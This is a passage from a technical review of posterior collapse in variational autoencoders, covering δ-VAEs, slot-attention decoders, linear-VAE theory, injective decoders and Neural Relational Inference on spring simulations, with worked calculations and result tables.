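| 0.15 | 8.1 | 120.3 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 0.10 | 4.8 | 156 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The top two models differed by 0.3 nats in ELBO. The first model's images looked good, but it produced a 3 when the input was an 8. The second usually produced the right digit with some variation. On Omniglot, 14 models had a negative ELBO below 91.2 nats, with rates from 0.0074 to 10.92.

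In the examples with an autoregressive decoder, z was independent of the input after ordinary training at a KL weight of 1. The run in the second row also used KL annealing. Alemi and colleagues recommend lowering the weight below 1, which they consider simpler than restricting the decoder. The bottom rows of the table show how much the likelihood can worsen if the weight is too low. The bits-back argument predicts a penalty, but it was tiny at a low rate. The best of 209 runs had a rate of zero and a negative ELBO of 80.2 nats, only 0.1 better than the model in the second row.

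### Setting a minimum for the KL term

Another approach keeps the decoder strong and stops the KL term from falling to zero. Free bits, the exemption that Kang tried on the robot controller, can also apply to groups of latent numbers. With λ as the exempt amount, the KL term becomes

Σⱼ max( λ, average KL of group j )

Chen and colleagues needed free bits even with their small window, because without them the decoder ignored z early in training. For CIFAR-10 they used a smoother version that raises or lowers the KL weight in steps of 10% to keep the KL term near a target.

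Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, kept the objective unchanged but chose the families of encoder and prior distributions so that the KL divergence between them can't be less than a fixed amount, δ. The simplest case uses Gaussians with different fixed variances. If the prior has variance 1 and the encoder always has variance 0.25, the KL is at least ½(0.25 − 1 − log 0.25), or 0.32 nats per latent dimension, whatever the mean.

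Their main model gives each row of the image its own latent numbers. The prior expects these to change slowly from row to row:

zₜ = α · zₜ₋₁ + noise

The encoder draws the numbers for each row independently, so it can't reproduce the prior's correlation. For n rows and one latent number per row, the KL is at least

½ [ (n − 2) · log(1 + α²) − log(1 − α²) ]

With 32 rows and α = 0.5, the minimum is about 3.5 nats. Raising α or adding latent numbers raises it. The loss includes these nats even when the decoder ignores z, so the decoder lowers the total loss if it can use them to predict the image better.

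The encoder also sees only the current row and those below it. The decoder already has the rows above, so encoding them would be redundant, whereas a latent that helps with several later rows adds to the KL term only once. This restriction alone did not prevent collapse. Without the minimum, the KL term fell below 10⁻⁸ bits per dimension after a few thousand training steps and never recovered.

Razavi and colleagues' δ-VAE scored 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.77 on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Their decoder without a latent had the same scores, so the latent neither improved nor harmed the likelihood. Chen and colleagues' best model, by contrast, was 0.03 bits worse than a decoder without a latent. On a large corpus of news text, the δ-VAE was worse than its baseline, at 3.58 nats per token against 3.55.

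To test whether z was useful, the researchers decoded the same z several times. The images shared their background colour, layout and object scale, while the details varied. They also trained a linear classifier to identify the ten CIFAR-10 classes from z. The best model, whose latent used 92 bits per image, reached 68% accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with a model's rate, but not necessarily with its likelihood.

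The alternatives were harder to train. With KL annealing, the KL term collapsed as its weight approached 1 under every schedule tested. The free bits method was sensitive to its settings, and lowering the KL weight often led to either collapse or a very large KL.

### Why a positive KL term is not enough

Razavi and colleagues call a positive rate a necessary condition for a meaningful latent, but it isn't sufficient. If the encoder with a fixed variance of 0.25 has a mean of zero for every image, the KL term is 0.32 nats per latent number, but z has the same distribution for every image and carries no information. This is why R is only an upper bound on I(x; z) in Alemi and colleagues' inequality.

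Razavi and colleagues gave the δ-VAE a slowly changing prior to force the KL up, then trained a second prior to match the encoder's average output, without changing the encoder or decoder. On CIFAR-10, the second prior cut the measured rate by about 30 bits per image, more than half. So more than half of the original KL term measured the mismatch with the first prior.

The decoder can ignore z even when z contains information about the image, as Kang's runs with free bits showed. Setting a minimum KL removes the penalty for storing that much information in z, but it doesn't make z useful to the decoder. The only direct test of whether the decoder uses z is to change z and measure how the output changes.

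A very small KL term does not prove that z carries no information either. Clapham and colleagues found class labels hidden in collapsed dimensions, most clearly in identifiable VAEs, whose prior depends on extra data such as the label itself. They could read the label from nearly every collapsed dimension of these models, but did no better than chance with ordinary VAEs of the same size. The KL term is also misleading for models trained on several samples of z at once. According to Melis and colleagues, the encoder in such models no longer approximates the exact posterior, so its KL from the prior is a highly biased estimate of the information in z.

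### Slots and the order of the patches

Some image models give each object in a picture its own latent vector, called a slot, without any labels showing where the objects are. A pretrained vision network turns the image into features, one vector for each small square patch. Slot attention then divides the patches among the slots, and each slot combines the features of its patches. A decoder has to reconstruct all the patch features from the slots. These models have no KL term, so the risk is latent bypass rather than posterior collapse.

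The weakest decoders see only the slots. Stronger, autoregressive decoders are trained with teacher forcing, predicting each patch from the slots and the true features of earlier patches. *SPOT* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of the gradient from each patch's reconstruction loss to the slots. With the usual order, left to right and top to bottom, the gradients from the first row and first column were much larger than the rest. The decoder has little context for the first patches, so it needs the slots there. It has plenty of context for later patches, so their loss gives the encoder only a weak training signal.

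Their remedy is to pick one of nine patch orders at random for the decoder at each training step. Eight combine different starting points and directions, and the ninth spirals out from the centre. A separate start token for each order indicates which one applies. A patch that comes late in one order comes early in another, so the decoder has to learn to use the slots everywhere. With this change, the gradients became much more even across the image.

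For an ideal decoder trained on log-likelihood, the slots reduce the expected loss by I(x; z) in total, and by the chain rule of probability this total is the same whatever order the patches are predicted in. These models train on squared error, so this result is only a guide, but it suggests that the nine orders mainly help training by making the decoder learn to use the slots for every patch.

Kakogeorgiou and colleagues combined this with self-training. They train one model, then a second whose encoder is also trained to match the object masks from the first model's decoder. A mask shows which slot each patch attends to most. The table shows how well the masks overlap with labelled objects on COCO, a set of everyday photographs (100 is a perfect score).

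| Training | Encoder's masks | Decoder's masks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Nine orders | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Self-training | 33.2 | 30.1 |
| Both | 33.7 | 34.7 |

Self-training alone made the encoder's slots match the objects better but made the decoder worse, which Kakogeorgiou and colleagues attribute to the decoder's tendency to neglect the slots. With the nine orders, the better slots improved the decoder too. The researchers also tried hiding all earlier patches from the decoder in a quarter of the training steps, but this lowered the overlap of the decoder's masks from 32.0 to 27.8.

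### Later tests and replacements

*SPOT* used the standard order at test time because averaging the masks from all nine orders raised the overlap only from 34.7 to 35.0. *Clink! Chop! Thud!* (2025), which links sounds to the objects that make them, uses SPOT as its image encoder and also got better results with all nine orders than with the standard one alone.

Zhao, Kannala and colleagues (2025), in *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, argue that nine hand-made orders can't capture the spatial relations in an image. Their decoder sees a random number of patches from random positions and predicts another randomly chosen patch. On COCO, removing the random orders lowered the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two ways of grouping pixels agree, from 22.1 to 19.9. For object pixels alone, it fell from 42.7 to 42.1, which is within the variation between runs.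 Random orders therefore mainly helped to separate objects from the background.

Their reproduction also shows that SPOT's advantage depends on the data. On COCO, SPOT scored 40.0 on object pixels, against 37.0 for DINOSAUR, an earlier slot model. On ClevrTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with complex textures, SPOT scored 77.1, against 89.4 for DINOSAUR. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the patch orders.

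Letting the decoder see part of the image can even help, according to Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*. If the decoder sees only the slots, each slot has to store where its object is as well as what it looks like. They computed slots from an image, then shifted the image before decoding. Two decoders that saw only the slots put the objects in their old positions, while an autoregressive decoder that also saw the shifted image's features put them in their new ones.

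Information preference is useful here because the decoder can get an object's position from the context, so the slot doesn't need to contain it and still fits when the object moves. Sabri and colleagues trained on single images and applied the model to videos, recomputing the slots at each frame. On YouTube-VIS, a set of labelled online videos, the model reached an adjusted Rand index of 86.6, which was 39.8 points above the best earlier method. They report that reusing the first frame's slots for the whole video also beat recent methods, although recomputing the slots helps with objects that appear later.

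These scores come from the decoder's attention, which shows which slot each patch draws on. They don't measure how much the reconstruction would change if the slots were different. The attention is enough for finding objects, and Sabri and colleagues discard the reconstruction after training. But a model that had to predict what the objects do next would need the slots to affect its output.

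## Linear models: collapse without a powerful decoder

The sentence and image decoders could ignore z because they saw earlier words or pixels. But a linear decoder that sees only z may also ignore a latent. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) shows this with a linear VAE, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

The decoder multiplies z by a matrix of weights, W, adds the mean of the data, μ, and treats everything else as Gaussian noise with the same variance, σ², in every coordinate. The encoder is linear as well. Writing N(m, S) for a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and I for the identity matrix:

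p(x | z) = N( Wz + μ, σ²I )

q(z | x) = N( V(x − μ), D )

V is the encoder's weight matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of variances that is the same for every input. The prior over z is a standard Gaussian. Averaging over z gives the model's distribution of the data, a Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. This model is probabilistic PCA, named after principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

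### What one latent is worth

Take data with a single coordinate of variance λ, and a single latent with weight w. The model's variance is then w² + σ², and its average log-likelihood is

−½ [ ln 2π + ln(w² + σ²) + λ / (w² + σ²) ]

The bracket is smallest when w² + σ² equals λ, so the best weight has w² = λ − σ². A square can't be negative, so if λ is below σ² the best weight is zero. Comparing the best weight with w = 0 gives the value of the latent when λ is above σ²:

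gain = ½ ( λ/σ² − 1 − ln(λ/σ²) )

In this model the encoder can match the exact posterior, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. The gain from using the latent is the drop in reconstruction loss, ½(λ/σ² − 1), minus the rise in the KL term, ½ ln(λ/σ²). The table gives both in nats.

| λ/σ² | Saved on reconstruction | KL term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.153 |
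| 4 | 1.500 | 0.693 | 0.807 |

At a ratio of 1.2, the KL term cancels nine tenths of the saving, and an encoder that is off by 0.01 nats makes the latent a net loss. At a ratio of 4, the latent is worth about 0.81 nats, and training should easily learn to use it. Below 1, even perfect training sets the weight to zero, because the decoder's noise is already wider than the data and a latent could only widen the model's distribution further.

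For data with many coordinates, the same calculation applies to each principal component, with λ as the variance along that direction (an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix). The best model with k latents uses the k directions with the largest variances, leaving out any whose variance is below σ². Latents therefore drop out one at a time as σ² increases.

Unlike the sentence and image decoders, a linear decoder that ignores z models the data badly when λ is half of σ², because its variance is twice the true variance. It ignores z because no nonzero value of w would improve the fit.

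### Fixed noise and learned noise

Lucas and colleagues asked whether the KL term causes collapse. They proved that for the linear VAE the ELBO has the same global maximum as the log-likelihood and adds no local maxima. The proof uses the fact that rotating the columns of W leaves the likelihood unchanged. The encoder's covariance D is diagonal, so the encoder can match the exact posterior only if the columns are orthogonal. If they are not, a small rotation towards orthogonality raises the ELBO, so the model was not at a maximum. In the linear case, then, collapse comes from the probabilistic model and would also occur with exact inference.

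Collapse depends on how σ² is set. If the model learns σ² along with the weights, the best value is the average variance of the directions that the latents leave out. Every direction that a latent covers has at least that much variance, so normally all the latents are useful. A collapsed solution is then a saddle point, because training can lower σ² and make the unused latents useful again. If the designer fixes σ² at too high a value, training cannot lower it, and the collapsed solution is the best one for that σ².

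Learning the noise level doesn't prevent the collapse of a latent that isn't needed to fit the data. Wang and colleagues sampled five-dimensional data from a model with one latent and fitted a model with two. At one of the best solutions, the extra latent has zero weight and its posterior equals the prior, so collapse can occur even when training succeeds.

Many public VAE implementations fix σ² at 1, and training on plain squared error fixes it implicitly. Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of fixing σ² in a nonlinear VAE with 200 latent variables on MNIST. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. The table shows averages over five runs. For the runs that trained with fixed σ², they tuned σ² to the trained networks before computing the ELBO (higher is better).

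| σ² at the start | Fixed σ²: collapsed | Fixed σ²: ELBO | Learned σ²: collapsed | Learned σ²: ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −1,098 | 74% | −1,022 |
| 1 | 27% | −1,018 | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | −1,191 | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | −2,091 | 23% | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | −1,745 | 27% | −1,039 |

When the noise variance σ² was fixed, lower values led to less collapse, as in the linear model. But the runs that learned σ² all ended with a value between 1.18 and 1.32, whatever value they started from, and their collapse still ranged from 23% to 74%. The linear model does not predict this, so deep networks seem to have local optima in which latents stay collapsed. The link between lower noise and less collapse also did not hold on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where fixing σ² at 1 collapsed 3% of the latents and fixing it at 0.1 collapsed 33%.

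The model with the best ELBO in the table had almost half of its latents collapsed. The models with no collapsed latents had by far the worst ELBOs, so selecting for the most active latents would have picked one of them.

### A threshold for deep networks

Li and colleagues looked for a version of this rule that covers nonlinear encoders and decoders. They started from the collapsed solution, in which the encoder outputs the prior and the decoder always outputs the mean of the data. Then they worked out whether any small change to the two networks could raise the ELBO. None can if

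β · σ² > largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance

With the KL weight β at 1, this is the point at which the linear model drops its last latent.

They tested the rule by raising σ² or β and recording when the KL term reached zero. On artificial Gaussian data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, it reached zero at σ² = 1. On CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, the predicted threshold was 23.78. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, they used convolutional networks, kept σ² at 1 and varied β, and the predicted threshold was 22.15. On both image datasets, the KL term reached zero near the predicted threshold.

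Li and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In the linear model, at least, the KL term is ½ ln(λ/σ²), which shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold, where its slope changes abruptly.

They also describe the criterion as independent of the architecture, which is too strong. Their proof considers only small changes, so it shows that the collapsed solution is a local maximum, but a better solution may exist further away. Suppose 99.5% of the data points are exactly zero and the rest are split evenly between 10σ and −10σ, where σ is the noise standard deviation. The variance is 0.5σ², so by the criterion the collapsed solution is stable. A decoder that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.25 nats per point, leaving out a constant. A nonlinear decoder could instead output 10σ when z is above 3.5, −10σ when z is below −3.5, and zero otherwise. With a Gaussian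 encoder, its reconstruction loss and KL term total about 0.06 nats. The optimum therefore uses z, even though a network close to collapse has no gradient that leads there.

The threshold also marks only the point at which every latent has collapsed. Individual latents can still collapse at a σ² of 1, far below 23.78, as they did in Lucas and colleagues' MNIST runs. Li and colleagues noticed that their latents seemed to collapse to the prior one after another, and suggested studying this further.

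The other limit, which matters more for forecasting, is that the decoder in the proof sees only z. Li and colleagues leave conditional models to future work. If the decoder also sees a context, it can explain much of the data's variance without z, and the covariance of the raw data is then the wrong quantity to compare with the noise.

### When the decoder also sees a context

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, solved the linear model with a context. The encoder computes z from the context c and the target y, and the decoder predicts y as a weighted sum of c and z plus noise of fixed variance σ². At the optimum, the decoder's weights on c are the ones that best predict y without any latent. What remains is the prediction error, and z can only explain that. If the error has variance θ along some direction, the best weight on the latent satisfies

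w² = θ − β · σ²

and is zero if the right-hand side is negative. With β = 1, this is the earlier result with θ in place of λ, and the gain formula carries over in the same way.

With a single coordinate, θ equals λ(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between context and target. When λ/σ² = 4, a latent is worth 0.81 nats without a context. A context with a correlation of 0.8 lowers θ/σ² to 1.44 and the latent's worth to 0.04 nats. Above a correlation of about 0.87, θ/σ² is below 1 and the best decoder ignores z. Every latent collapses if the context equals the target, and the fewest collapse if the two are independent.

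Linear models give the clearest theory of why a forecaster ignores its latent. Ann's position a fraction of a second from now correlates almost perfectly with her last recorded position. Her position may vary by many metres over a recording, but Ben could help to explain only the variance that her own past leaves unexplained. If this remaining variance is smaller than the noise variance the decoder assumes, the best linear model doesn't use the latent, even if Ben does affect her path.

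Dang and colleagues checked the result on MNIST. The model received the bottom left quarter of a digit and predicted the other three quarters. They trained separate models on the digits 1, 9 and 7, whose 16 largest values of θ add up to 6.4, 13.4 and 18.6. The most latents collapsed in the models for 1 and the fewest in the models for 7, whether the networks were linear, fully connected or convolutional. The test supports the idea that the leftover variance matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because images of a 1 may vary less than images of a 7.

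The theorem requires the noise variance σ² to be fixed. If the model learned σ², the noise would shrink along with the prediction error. A context that cut the error variance by the same factor in every direction would then leave each ratio θ/σ² unchanged, and the latents would not collapse. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to cause collapse in a linear model, but it does cause collapse when the decoder's noise variance is fixed at a level that suits the raw data and is too high for what the context leaves unexplained.

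Dang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including lowering β or σ², reducing the correlation between context and target, and fixing the encoder's variance. They tested a fixed variance on a linear VAE without a context, using settings at which only two of five directions were worth keeping. Three of the five latents collapsed when the encoder variance was learned, and none collapsed when it was fixed at 1. But the decoder used only two directions of the data in both cases. Fixing the variance let the model spread those two directions over all five latents without adding any information to z.

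### Decoders that cannot ignore their latent

Wang and colleagues proved that the exact posterior collapses only when the likelihood is the same for every value of z. Statisticians call such a latent non-identifiable, because no amount of data could reveal its value. In the linear model, a latent is non-identifiable when its weight is zero.

A model can fit the data perfectly even when its latent is useless, as in Alemi and colleagues' two-cluster example, so the likelihood alone does not rule out non-identifiability.

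To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues make the decoder injective, so that different values of z always give different output distributions. For nonlinear networks they use Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions. The decoder passes z through one such map, pads the result with zeros up to the size of the data, and passes it through another. They prove that this decoder can generate any distribution that an ordinary VAE can. For text, the decoder receives z together with a summary of the earlier words, so two values of z give different predictions even after the same words.

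On Fashion-MNIST, with a nine-layer decoder, all of the injective model's latents were active, compared with 10% for an ordinary VAE, and the average log-likelihood rose from −258.8 to −242.3. On Yahoo texts, 80% of its latents were active, compared with none for the ordinary VAE, but the log-likelihood only rose from −519.7 to −519.5. On Yelp reviews, the injective model's log-likelihood was −634.2, worse than the −631.0 of a VAE with extra encoder updates. When the decoder sees the previous words, forcing it to respond to z brings almost no gain in likelihood, as the small conditional mutual information would suggest.

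Injectivity also doesn't prevent near-collapse. A linear decoder with a weight of 0.001 is injective, but its posterior is almost identical to the prior. If λ is below σ², the ELBO keeps improving as the weight approaches zero, so training can bring an injective decoder arbitrarily close to collapse. The encoder may also still collapse by itself. Training is slower because it requires gradients of gradients.

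Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, object that injective decoders rule out only the extreme case and restrict the architecture. They keep an ordinary network and add a latent reconstruction loss:

‖ Eμ( D(z) ) − z ‖²

The model draws z at random, decodes it with the decoder D, and feeds the output to the encoder, whose mean Eμ should return the original z. If two values of z gave the same output, the encoder could not recover both. The loss therefore pushes the decoder to respond to z everywhere, including between the points where the encoder places real data. The weight of this loss rises gradually from zero during training, because the model could otherwise learn to reproduce z and neglect the data.

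The table compares the share of active latents and the KL term in nats on two of their datasets.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, active | Fashion-MNIST, KL | CelebA, active | CelebA, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 13% | 7.1 | 47% | 40.9 |
| VAE with KL weight 0.1 | 22% | 18.1 | 99% | 137.2 |
| Injective decoder | 42% | 25.2 | 100% | 307.7 |
| Latent reconstruction loss | 41% | 12.4 | 100% | 63.9 |

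The new loss activated about as many latents as the injective decoder, with a much smaller KL term. Compared with the ordinary VAE, it raised the estimated information between image and latent from 2.11 to 3.32 nats on Omniglot, but lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST, from 3.84 to 3.77. The comparison tables don't include likelihoods, so the effect on fit is unclear. In the linear model, a remedy that forces w² up to λ lowers the log-likelihood by 0.12 nats when λ is half of σ².

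Song and colleagues also tested the decoder directly by adding noise to z. A deep VAE trained on photographs of faces produced nearly the same picture each time, but the pictures varied more after further training with the new loss. In principle the loss suits conditional models, since no encoder can recover z from an output that doesn't depend on it. But they tried it only on decoders without a context.

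*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) tests a decoder with a context. An ordinary VAE samples each latent number by adding noise of size s, the encoder's standard deviation, to the mean. Demisse's model adds noise of size sᵃ, where the exponent a (the λ of the title) is at least 1, but still computes the KL term from s. Because s is normally below 1, the decoder receives a cleaner signal than the KL term accounts for. Demisse argues that collapse sets in when the reconstruction gradient fades faster than the pull of the KL term as s approaches 1, and that the exponent strengthens the reconstruction gradient. The exponent has to act early, because it no longer changes the noise once s reaches 1.

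The test used a PixelCNN decoder with teacher forcing on CIFAR-10. The ordinary VAE scored 3.518 bits per dimension, and 378 of its 512 latents collapsed. The modified model scored 3.494 and had no collapsed latents. Its decoder depended about six times as much on z, by a measure based on how strongly each latent affects the decoder's output. The modified model's reconstructions also kept details of the input that the ordinary model lost.

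The near-equal scores are harder to interpret. A formula sets each exponent during training, and with the setting used here it makes the variance of the actual noise about 0.001 in nearly every latent. The KL divergence between such a narrow distribution and the prior is roughly 3 nats per latent, or 1,500 nats per image, while the two scores differ by only 51 nats per image. If the reported score uses the same KL term as the training objective, it leaves out much of the actual KL divergence, and the modified model may be a considerably worse model of images.

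The strong setting also produced worse samples from the prior than a milder one. On Omniglot, Demisse scored 256 random samples from each model. The strong setting, with a noise variance of about 0.01, scored −2,167. The milder setting, with a variance of about 0.16, scored −1,776, the best of all the models compared, and still kept 29 of its 30 latents active.

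## The particle model that learned to ignore its springs

Most of the latent variables discussed so far had no correct value to check the encoder against. In a simulation of particles that pull on each other through invisible springs, we know which pairs are connected. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) used such simulations in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* to test a VAE whose latent variable is a graph. Their model, Neural Relational Inference (NRI), infers from the particles' movements alone which pairs interact and how they affect each other. They warned that its decoder can learn to ignore the graph, and they changed both the training and the architecture to prevent this.

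In the spring simulation, five or ten particles move in a two-dimensional box and bounce off its walls. A spring connects each pair with probability 0.5. The training data contain every particle's position and velocity at 49 moments, 0.1 seconds apart. The encoder reads the whole recording and outputs a graph. The decoder uses the graph and the particles' state at one moment to predict their state at the next.

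### From movements to edges

The encoder doesn't know the graph, so it passes messages between all pairs. Five particles form 20 ordered pairs, because the edge from A to B and the edge from B to A are separate latent variables. Starting from each particle's whole trajectory xᵢ, the encoder applies four small networks in turn:

hᵢ = f₀(xᵢ)

hⱼᵢ = f₁(hⱼ, hᵢ)

h′ᵢ = f₂(Σⱼ hⱼᵢ)

h′ⱼᵢ = f₃(h′ⱼ, h′ᵢ)

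After the second equation, the vector for a pair depends only on the trajectories of those two particles. This can mislead the encoder if particles A and B each have a spring to particle C, because both swing towards C and may seem to pull on each other. The last two equations add information about all the other particles to each pair's vector, which helps the encoder separate the interactions.

The final vector for each pair contains K numbers, one for each edge type, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. For springs, K is 2. The two types have no names, so the researchers scored each result under the labelling that gave the higher accuracy.

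The decoder needs one type for each edge, but gradients can't pass through a hard choice between types. NRI therefore uses a soft version of the choice, the concrete distribution:

zⱼᵢ = softmax( (h′ⱼᵢ + g) / τ )

Here g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the type with the largest noisy score would give an exact sample from the encoder's probabilities, and the softmax approximates this pick more closely as the temperature τ approaches zero. Suppose an edge has scores of 1 and 0, the noise adds 0.2 and 0.5, and τ is 0.5, the value Kipf and colleagues used. The softmax then gives roughly (0.80, 0.20). During training the decoder treats this edge as 80% the first type and 20% the second, while at test time each edge has exactly one type.

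The decoder has a separate message network fₖ for each edge type k:

mⱼᵢ = Σₖ zⱼᵢ,ₖ · fₖ(xⱼ, xᵢ)

μᵢ = xᵢ + g( xᵢ, Σⱼ mⱼᵢ )

In these equations, xᵢ is the particle's current state, g is another network, and μᵢ is the predicted next state. (The paper's equation leaves xᵢ out of g, but the published code includes it.) The decoder's output distribution is a Gaussian around μᵢ with fixed variance σ². The prior gives every edge type the same probability, so when the encoder puts all its probability on one type for an edge, that edge adds log K to the KL term, or 0.69 nats when K is 2.

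### Constant velocity as a shortcut

A particle's velocity hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so a decoder can predict the next position well from the current position and velocity, without knowing about any springs. Kipf and colleagues call such a decoder degenerate. They argue that it scores only marginally worse than one that uses the edges, because the ordinary reconstruction term only measures one-step predictions.

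A small example shows how little the edges can be worth. Take two particles on a line, one metre apart, with a spring between them. Webb, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems*, reproduced the simulation with few changes, using a spring constant of 0.1 newtons per metre and a mass of 1 kilogram. The spring then accelerates each particle by 0.1 metres per second squared. Kipf and colleagues do not state their noise variance, but Pervez, in *Graph Sampling for Neural Relational Inference*, a tutorial built on their code, sets it to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the decoder assumes a constant velocity, its error in position after one step is

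½ × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0005 metres

and the cost of that error is

0.0005² / (2 × 5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.0025 nats

Over 48 predictions for each of two particles, this comes to 0.24 nats. Knowing about the spring would improve the reconstruction term by that amount, but being certain about two edges adds 2 ln 2 = 1.39 nats to the KL term. The objective is therefore higher if the decoder ignores the edges and the encoder outputs the prior. The two edges always agree, since a spring pulls on both ends, but the prior treats them as independent, so the KL term counts both.

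A decoder that ignores the edges can do better than assuming constant velocity. Half of all pairs have a spring, so it can assume a half-strength spring between every pair. Its acceleration is then wrong by 0.05 whether or not there is a spring, and the penalty for ignoring the edges falls to 0.06 nats.

These numbers depend on σ² and the sampling interval, which seem to have nothing to do with the graph. If σ² were below about 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, the constant-velocity decoder would do worse than one that uses the edges. The same would happen if the motion were recorded every 0.2 seconds. Each error would be four times as large and add 16 times as much to the loss, so even with half as many predictions the total would be 1.92 nats. The more finely researchers sample a motion in time, the more easily a decoder can predict it without the latent variable.

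The example counts only positions, but NRI also predicts velocities. Within one step, the spring changes each velocity by 0.01 metres per second, which raises a constant-velocity decoder's loss by 1 nat per particle. Over the whole recording the increase is 96 nats, far more than the edges add to the loss. The published code also rescales positions and velocities to lie between −1 and 1, so none of these figures applies exactly. But they suggest that on the spring data, even the one-step objective should favour a decoder that uses the graph.

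Training can still produce a decoder that ignores the graph. Kipf and colleagues often saw this at learning rates well above their usual 0.0005. The failure resembles the lagging encoder in the sentence models, where training got stuck although a better solution existed. With position-only data, such as most recordings of pedestrians, ignoring the edges may instead be the better solution under the training objective.

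### Predicting ten steps at a time

The first of the two remedies in Kipf et al. replaces one-step predictions with rollouts. The decoder receives the true state at the first time step, predicts the second, and uses that prediction to predict the third. It receives the true state again after every M = 10 steps. Gradients flow back through all ten steps.

In the example, the constant-velocity decoder's error after n steps is 0.0005 · n² metres, which adds 0.0025 · n⁴ nats to the loss. Summed over n from 1 to 10, this is about 63 nats per particle for a single rollout. The table shows how much ignoring a spring adds to the loss over a full recording of both particles, if the acceleration stays constant. Encoding two edges with certainty adds 1.39 nats in every row.

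| Training | Constant velocity | Half-strength spring |
|---|---|---|
| One step, positions only | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| One step, positions and velocities | 96 | 24 |
| Ten-step rollouts, positions only | 551 | 138 |

Multi-step prediction is equivalent to an ordinary VAE whose decoder has less context, although Kipf and colleagues describe it as a departure from the usual VAE. The decoder makes 48 predictions from only five true states, and its output is still a proper probability distribution over the recording. Within a rollout, this distribution treats the ten states as independent given the starting state and the graph. Real trajectories violate this assumption unless the graph explains the forces. In terms of Melis and colleagues' theorem, the decoder can compensate for the assumption only by using z, much as the small-window decoder did for images.

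Kipf and colleagues did not report results without rollouts. Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020) tested this on springs in *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*. They followed the original set-up but varied the length of the recordings. The table shows graph accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

| Output steps | Teacher forcing | Model's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99 | 99 |
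| 20 | 65 | 81 |
| 8 | 63 | 80 |
| 4 | 54 | 69 |

As the calculation with velocities would suggest, teacher forcing recovered the graph just as well as rollouts on the 40-step data for which Kipf and colleagues designed them. Rollouts helped by 15 to 17 points when the recordings were shorter. The encoder also had less data in those runs, which may explain part of the drop in both columns. A larger encoder did not help, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that short sequences contain too little information about how the particles' movements are related.

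Xiao and colleagues expected teacher forcing to do better. In their own model, which infers a new graph every few steps, it made training converge faster but to a lower accuracy. Because teacher forcing leads in the early epochs, a researcher who stops training soon could wrongly conclude that it works better.

### One network per edge type

The interaction network, an earlier decoder, computes all messages with a single network that takes the edge type as an input. That network can ignore the type if a few of its weights are zero. Kipf and colleagues' second remedy gives each edge type its own network, which they say makes the dependence on the type "more explicit and harder to be ignored by the model".

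It is still possible to ignore. Suppose the two networks learn the same function f. The entries of zⱼᵢ always sum to 1, so

mⱼᵢ = zⱼᵢ,₁ · f(xⱼ, xᵢ) + zⱼᵢ,₂ · f(xⱼ, xᵢ) = f(xⱼ, xᵢ)

The message is then the same for every graph, so the likelihood doesn't depend on z, and by Wang and colleagues' theorem the exact posterior equals the prior. If the encoder's output is uninformative early in training, both networks receive the same mixture of pairs with and without springs, and each gets the lowest loss by learning an average force. Their different random starting weights may help them specialize, but the objective doesn't require them to differ.

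Fixing one edge type's network at zero, so that this type always means "no edge", blocks this route. A particle then receives information about another only through an edge that the encoder has switched on, as in the message passing of the first section. A decoder that still ignores z must make all messages constant or leave them unused, and predict each particle from its own state alone. Setting an edge to zero therefore has a definite meaning, which it lacks when both edge types use learned networks. NRI as originally tested on springs doesn't have this guarantee, because both of its edge types send messages. Kipf and colleagues fixed a "no edge" type for the Kuramoto model, described below, and for recordings of a walking person.

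Even with a "no edge" type, the encoder can switch on every edge for every input, as happened with the basketball data. The decoder then needs its messages, but the graph contains no information. A prior that favours missing edges discourages this. For the walking data, Kipf and colleagues gave "no edge" a prior probability of 0.91 and each of three other types 0.03. An edge that is certainly missing adds 0.09 nats to the KL term and one that certainly exists adds 3.5, so an edge is worthwhile only if the decoder gains at least 3.4 nats from it. This makes the graphs sparser, but it also removes edges with weak effects.

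Pervez's tutorial combines a fixed "no edge" type with a single message network and rollouts over the whole recording. Graph accuracy for five particles was 51% in the first epoch. By the second, the squared error had fallen by nearly 90%, but accuracy was only 57%. The decoder had therefore first learned to move the particles roughly correctly with a nearly random graph. Accuracy then rose to 94% by the tenth epoch. The tutorial run has no control that omits the fixed type, so it shows only that the combination works without separate learned networks.

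Kipf and colleagues did not train NRI with a single network for all types to see what the second remedy contributes, and Xiao and colleagues also kept separate networks throughout. The evidence for this remedy is therefore the argument for it and the fact that the complete model works.

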